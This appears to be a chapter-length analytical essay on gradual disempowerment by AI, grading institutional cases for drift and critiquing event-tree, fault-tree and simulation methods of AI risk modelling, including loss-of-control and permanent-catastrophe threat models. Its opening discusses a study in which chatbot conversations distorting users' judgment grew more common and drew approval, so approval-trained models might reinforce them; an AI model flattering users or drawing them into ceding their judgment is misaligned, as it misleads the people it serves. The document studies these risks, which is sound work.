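The researchers also sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common over the year, especially from about June. A shift towards more personal topics does not fully explain the rise, but the researchers could not rule out that different people had started leaving ratings. Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training a chatbot to maximise approval might make the problem worse. The researchers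 tested this with a standard model of the kind companies use to reward good answers, but the test was inconclusive, as the model's scores did little to encourage or discourage such behaviour.

These findings are weak evidence about institutions. A man who lets a chatbot write his messages to his girlfriend has given up some control over his own life, but no court or parliament works differently as a result. The researchers also examined consumer conversations one at a time, which cannot show what happens when a ministry or a bank builds AI into its procedures.

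The effect on an institution also depends on whether people's errors point in the same direction. Suppose chatbots mislead 1% of voters into switching sides in a two-party election. If half switch each way, the result doesn't change. If all switch to the same party, its lead grows by two percentage points, which would decide many close elections. The study measured how often conversations carried a risk of distortion, but not whether the distortions favoured any party or cause.

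Evidence about institutions would have to come from the people who run them. For example, a researcher could record how often benefits officers overrule an AI recommendation, and whether that rate falls each year while the statute stays the same. *Who's in Charge?* makes it more plausible that officers would defer to AI too readily, since some people evidently do so in private life. But officers have training, colleagues and supervisors, and people can appeal their decisions.

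### Grading the cases

The four conditions for drift that applied to the minimum wage give the following results:

| Case | Fixed rule? | Changed circumstances? | Changed effect? | Available update? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peru's first emergency payment** | Yes, in how SISFOH classified households | Yes, the lockdown | Probably, but without an earlier error rate | Yes, and ministers soon added payments | Brief drift, then mostly layering, with doubtful relevance to AI |
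| **Fair use in the United States** | The text is fixed, but its application is in dispute | Yes, AI training | It varies between courts | Yes, through Congress or the courts | Drift before 2025, and closest to conversion since |
| **The EU AI Act** | No, legislators added rules | Yes, new AI products | Too early to measure | The Act is itself an update | Layering |
| **Rules that depend on American wages** | Yes, for a tax with a constant rate | Yes, but mostly before the AI boom | Yes, lower revenue relative to national income | Yes, a different rate or tax base | Drift, with AI's contribution undetermined |
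| **Conversations with Claude** | The study did not examine a rule | Yes, wide use of chatbots | Nobody has measured one for an institution | Not applicable | Undetermined |

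## Can a risk model built from events represent gradual change?

Most drift has no clear starting date. The long fall in American workers' share of national income has none, for example, whereas Peru's emergency payments followed a lockdown that began on a known day. This is awkward for people who assess the risks of AI, because they have borrowed many of their methods from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers describe an accident as a series of events and estimate how likely each one is.

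*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces these methods to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate how likely a complex system was to fail catastrophically.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from one event and branches at each later success or failure, with a probability on each branch. Suppose a nuclear plant loses power from the grid once every ten years on average. A diesel generator should then start, and if it doesn't, a battery should keep the cooling pumps running. With invented probabilities, the tree has three endings:

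| After the grid fails | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Generator starts (98%) | Cooling continues | 0.098 |
| Generator fails (2%), battery works (90%) | Cooling continues | 0.0018 |
| Generator fails (2%), battery fails (10%) | Cooling stops | 0.0002 |

The last figure comes from multiplying along the branches: 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or once in 5,000 years.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the unwanted outcome back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Cooling stops if the plant loses all power or if the pumps break. The plant loses all power only if the grid, the generator and the battery all fail. If the pumps break once in about 3,300 years (0.0003 per year), the total risk of cooling stopping is about 0.0005 per year. More than half comes from the pumps, which the event tree above left out because it began with the grid.

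These calculations work only if each probability is conditional on what has already gone wrong. Suppose floods cause half of the generator failures and always ruin the battery too. Once the generator has failed, the chance that the battery fails is 55% instead of 10%, so the plant loses all power five and a half times as often as it would if the failures were independent. An engineer who tested the generator and the battery separately would not discover this.

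### What AI risk methods ask assessors to do

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have written the most detailed adaptation of the engineering method. An assessor takes one feature of an AI system, such as its ability to plan, and writes a scenario that leads from an initiating event through intermediate steps to a harm. Each link is a "discrete transformation", such as the use of a capability or the crossing of a threshold. A simple scenario might have three parts:

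P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

New AI systems have no long records of failures, so assessors choose from broad probability bands, most of them a factor of ten wide, instead of giving exact probabilities. They also rate severity from 1 to 6. A table then converts the two ratings into a risk level between 0 and 9. For example, a scenario with a 3% chance of killing 1,000 people scores 6.

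The framework does include slow harm. Its list of ways a risk can spread or grow includes "accumulation", in which small harms add up to a major one, and political effects that undermine democratic institutions. One of its six categories for reporting results, "governance breakdown", covers the deterioration of political and administrative structures as well as their collapse.

An assessor who follows the instructions could still miss drift. The list that includes accumulation is optional, and the protocol that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for standard assessments omits it. Assessors also estimate the chance of harm within a fixed period, such as one year or five years, and the minimum wage took much longer than that to lose a third of its value.

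The severity scale is another obstacle because it measures deaths, financial damage, unemployment and similar losses. In the milder forms of gradual disempowerment, people grow richer while they lose influence. This would hardly register on the scale until the top level, which includes "near-total value capture by AI".

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses exact quantities where Wisakanto and colleagues use bands. It defines risk as the frequency of the triggering event, multiplied by the probability that the whole sequence follows and by the resulting harm. The method was developed for cyberattacks, which suit it well. If ten criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $10 million a year.

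They first make this estimate for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how much an AI system would raise each number, given its scores on relevant tests, and a computer draws thousands of combinations of values from the experts' ranges. The result is a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

The first estimate, without AI, would be very useful for studying institutions. Most of the fall in the American labour share came before the present AI boom, so a model without that baseline would attribute the whole fall to AI. The rest of the method suits drift poorly, because drift has no attackers and no attempts to count. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They hope to cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but do not claim that the method applies to diffuse risks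 that depend on effects cascading over time, such as labour market disruption.

Jackson and colleagues limit their scope in a similar way. Their paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts and concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and parts of the loss-of-control problem. It leaves out labour displacement and algorithmic bias, though they say some of its questions may apply there too. They point out that the engineering tradition relies on assessors being able to specify in advance how a system might fail. It is doubtful that assessors can do this for an AI model, and even more doubtful that they can do it for a parliament.

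The three papers come from overlapping groups, since Murray and Wisakanto also co-wrote the workshop paper. But their choices could matter beyond the field. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code of practice for the EU's AI Act tells developers to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling without defining them. If regulators adopt methods designed for attacks and accidents, developers will quantify those risks, and slow institutional change may look like a smaller risk only because nobody has quantified it.

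### Which types of change fit a tree

Layering fits easily into an event tree because legislators have to enact each new layer. Suppose an assessor estimates a 40% chance that a parliament will let an AI system decide benefit claims alongside human officials, a 50% chance that the ministry will then close the human office as claims move to the AI system, and an 80% chance that parliament will not reopen it after that. The chance that claimants end up with no official to talk to is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%. Opponents can also use the tree to identify the three points where they could intervene.

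Conversion by courts can be modelled in much the same way. The first branch is a court's decision to accept a new reading of a rule, and the later branches are appeals and the rulings of other courts. Because courts follow precedent, the assessor would give a second court a higher chance of adopting the new reading once the first had done so. The two California judges who disagreed about fair use within two days show how hard these probabilities are to estimate, but the tree's structure still fits the process.

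Other forms of change are harder to represent as a tree of events. The YMCA's leaders may never have made a decision that could serve as the root. Slow displacement would need a branch for every worker who left a state enterprise, so it is simpler to treat the share who have left as a single quantity and estimate how fast it grows.

Drift has no starting event, so a fault tree suits it better than an event tree, because a fault tree begins with the outcome. The outcome might be that a rule has lost half its effect, which happens if circumstances keep eroding it and nobody updates it. Engineers already treat something that fails to happen as a fault, such as a generator that does not start. But a generator has to start at a particular moment, while a legislature could update a rule in any year, so the assessor has to estimate the chance of no update by year t.

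A modeler can split that estimate into steps. For an update to happen, lawmakers have to notice the problem, supporters of an update have to agree on a bill, and the bill has to pass. If the chances of these steps in a given year are 50%, 50% and 40%, the chance of an update that year is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%.

### A rule that shrinks every year

Suppose a benefit loses 5% of its remaining effect every year, and that lawmakers have a 10% chance each year of restoring it in full. An assessor wants to know how likely the benefit is to fall below half its original effect before anyone updates it. Without an update, the remaining effect is

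after 13 years: 0.95¹³ ≈ 51%

after 14 years: 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49%

The benefit therefore first falls below half after 14 years. The chance that lawmakers have not updated it by then is

0.9¹⁴ ≈ 23%

If prices rise faster and the benefit shrinks by 10% a year instead, it falls below half after only seven years, and the chance of no update by then is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The risk has roughly doubled, although the lawmakers are just as likely to act in any given year and nobody has made a new decision.

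An assessor looking five years ahead would give both cases a probability of zero. After five years the benefit would still have 77% of its effect in the slower case and 59% in the faster one. The assessor would record no risk during the years when lawmakers could most easily correct the problem.

The calculation so far has kept the yearly chance of an update at 10%, but in practice the chance may depend on how far the rule has decayed. Labour law suggests it can fall, because shrinking unions had less to offer the politicians who might have helped them. Health insurance suggests it can rise, because insurers and hospitals came to accept reform once drift began to hurt them too. In the second row below, the yearly chance starts at 10% and shrinks in proportion to the benefit. In the third, it grows as the benefit shrinks, reaching 20% when half the benefit is gone.

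| Yearly chance of an update | Benefit shrinks 5% a year | Benefit shrinks 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays at 10%** | 23% | 48% |
| **Falls as the benefit shrinks** | 34% | 58% |
| **Rises as the benefit shrinks** | 12% | 35% |

The percentages are the chance that the benefit falls below half before anyone updates it. In the slower case, that chance is almost three times as high if decay weakens the people who want an update as if it provokes them.

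All of these calculations would fit in an event tree with one branch per year, but what drives the result would be hard to see in the tree. The rate at which the benefit shrinks doesn't appear on any branch and only determines how many branches there are. The dependence between decay and the chance of an update appears as a slightly different number on each branch, but an assessor who estimated each branch separately would have no particular reason to make those numbers differ.

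An assessor could estimate the yearly chance of an update from history, but the estimate would be misleading if that chance has since fallen. Congress raised the federal minimum wage 22 times between 1938 and 2009. Some of those increases came in stages under a single law, so suppose that Congress acted only 11 times in those 71 years. Its yearly chance of acting would have been about 15%, and the chance of 17 years without an increase would have been about 6%. Such a gap could be bad luck, especially as people write about this rule because the gap has been so long. But it could also mean that the chance of an update has fallen.

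The choice of period also matters, because a benefit that lawmakers restore in year 8 starts to shrink again in year 9. In the 5% case with a constant yearly chance, the probability of at least one 14-year stretch without an update is 23% over 14 years but about 73% over 40.

The threshold of one half is also arbitrary, because a tree must have a point at which harm counts as having occurred, even though the person receiving the benefit loses a little every year. Existing models of continuous change, such as the differential equations ecologists use for animal populations, are suited to processes like this.

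### A simulation of eroding capacity

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, the researcher Subramanyam Sahoo applies such a model to governments that rely on AI. The quantity that changes is human capacity, by which he means an institution's ability to challenge and modify what AI systems recommend. In plain notation, his equation is

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

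D is the share of decisions that the institution leaves to AI, from 0 to 1. U is 1 in a year when the institution does not use its own capacity, and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegates every decision and does not use its own capacity (D = 1, U = 1) therefore loses 17% of that capacity a year. Weaker institutions delegate more, so D rises as capacity falls, which causes further decline.

In the simulation, an institution becomes unable to recover after 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as formal procedures for contesting an AI system's decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. When Sahoo varies the two erosion rates, the time without safeguards ranges from 8 to 50 years. He concludes that the timing is uncertain but that institutions will eventually reach this point unless they are redesigned with protected budgets and compulsory human deliberation.

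The model starts from rates and allows a decline to speed itself up, as the worked example required. This form suits drift, but the model's numbers are much less convincing.

Capacity can never grow in the printed equation. The expression in brackets is at most 1, so an institution can keep its capacity or lose some, but it cannot add any by training people. If it delegates anything at all, its capacity falls towards zero whatever the rates are. The finding that institutions always end up there is therefore an assumption of the equation. If the institution in the worst case, which loses 17% of its remaining capacity a year, also rebuilt 5% of its original capacity every year through hiring and training, its capacity would level off at 0.05 / 0.17, or about 29% of the original. The printed equation also cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for his redesigned institutions, so his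 simulation presumably contains something that the paper leaves out.

Whether 29% would be enough depends on the point of no return, which the paper's text doesn't quantify. The date is very sensitive to where that point is set. At a loss of 17% a year, capacity drops below half in year 4, below a tenth in year 13 and below a twentieth in year 17. The paper is also inconsistent about how much the safeguards help. It gives 25 to 35 years in one passage, 25 years plus or minus four in a chart, and an added five to ten years in another passage.

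Sahoo takes the erosion rates of 8% and 9% from research on organisations and skills, but he converts some of the figures wrongly. He reports an experiment in which people's ability to correct an AI system's decisions fell by 10–15% a month, but treats this as support for a similar loss per year, when a loss of 10% a month would come to about 72% a year. For the decay of unused skills, he also cites an article titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", which concerns memory that lasts for seconds and, judging by its title, found no decay over time.

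The historical test is the weakest part of the paper. According to the paper, US federal spending on prevention, including research, planning and preparedness, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 after adjusting for inflation, and its share of all federal spending fell from about 86% to 52%. These percentages cannot be right, because $150 billion is 86% of about $174 billion, and the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007.

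Even if the dollar figures are correct, they imply a decline of less than 3% a year, about a third of either assumed rate. They also measure money, which may be a poor guide to expertise, and they come from a period when governments delegated very few decisions to AI. The figures are compatible with Sahoo's idea that emergencies crowd out prevention, but they can't show how quickly officials would lose the ability to overrule a machine.

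His dates should therefore not be treated as forecasts. The paper is more useful for its suggestions about what to measure, such as how often officials challenge AI recommendations and how long experts stay in jobs devoted to prevention. Measuring these repeatedly could provide an erosion rate based on data from institutions themselves.

### A scale for human influence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the October 2026 analysis of how AI could cause a permanent catastrophe, also describes human influence as a quantity that changes over time. Its measure of human agency runs from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where their influence is strong. The paper says that this scale is not calibrated. Lower values are worse, but nobody could yet say whether a country was at 0.6 or 0.7.

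The paper also doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people. A value of 0.5 might mean that everyone had half their former influence, or that half the population had kept all of theirs and the rest had none. Lost influence would probably be much easier to restore in the second case, if those who still had influence wanted to restore it.

The endpoint of an event tree should distinguish low human influence from permanently lost influence. A country where people have little influence this year could still have elections, skilled officials and other realistic means of recovering it, while a country where they have more could be losing those means. A tree that ended in "low human influence" would treat the first country as the worse case.

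The analysis also keeps a separate place in its arithmetic for permanent losses that happen without any sudden catastrophe. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe, and half of such catastrophes would be irreversible. Suppose also that, if no catastrophe happens, there is a 3% chance that people gradually and permanently lose their influence. The total risk is then

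0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 3.9%

A tree that began with the catastrophe would give 1% and miss three-quarters of the risk. According to the paper, assessors can leave out the second term only if they explicitly assume that it is zero. Methods designed for attacks and accidents leave it out because they cover only those events, and their users could easily mistake the result for the total risk.

### Splitting a process into decisions

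A defender of event-based models could reply that any gradual path can be split into decisions, such as a ministry signing a contract, a committee declining to schedule a bill, or an agency not replacing a retiring inspector. Even a year in which nothing happens can be a branch. The worked example supports this, since fourteen yearly branches gave exactly the right answer.

Splitting a gradual change into steps also has practical advantages. Murray and colleagues argue that a sequence of steps shows where a single measure could block a whole path, and that a definite number is easier to check later than a word such as "significantly". For example, someone could score the forecast "There is a 23% chance that Congress will not update this rule by 2040", but "Institutions are eroding" is too vague to score.

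The opposing view is that splitting a process into decisions loses its cause. Imagine 20 ministries, each with a 50% chance of replacing most of its caseworkers with AI. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, and an assessor would rightly ignore it. Now suppose that everything depends on whether AI becomes cheaper than a caseworker, which is equally likely to happen or not. Each ministry has a 95% chance of switching if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Each still has a 50% chance overall, so interviews with individual ministers might produce the same estimates as before. But the chance that all 20 switch is now

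0.5 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 18%

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on a common cause, the competitive pressure that pushes every firm and government towards AI at once. It is a larger-scale version of the flood that disables both the generator and the battery.

An assessor can include the common cause by making the price of AI the first branch of the event tree, so the objection is too strong if it means that event trees can never represent common causes. But the assessor has to know about the cause already. Studying each decision closely is a poor way to discover it, because each minister would explain her choice, perhaps correctly, by her own budget and backlog.

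Feedback is harder to add to the model than a common cause. If each ministry that adopts AI makes adoption cheaper for the next, the price is both a cause and a result of adoption. A tree cannot represent this loop because it only branches forwards. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one thing depends on others, can link many scenarios at once. But an ordinary Bayesian network cannot contain a loop either, so the assessor has to include a separate price and number of adopters for each year. Wisakanto and colleagues list better network models, including ones that represent feedback, as future work. Jackson and colleagues write that current methods cannot handle the number of interacting variables that AI risk involves.

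The argument for event trees is stronger than the argument against them when institutions change through layering or through conversion by courts, because identifiable people take the important steps and could have acted differently. An assessor of drift would do better to estimate first how fast the rule is decaying and why, then how that decay changes the chance that the rule is updated, and only then draw an event tree to find the dates on which somebody could still act.
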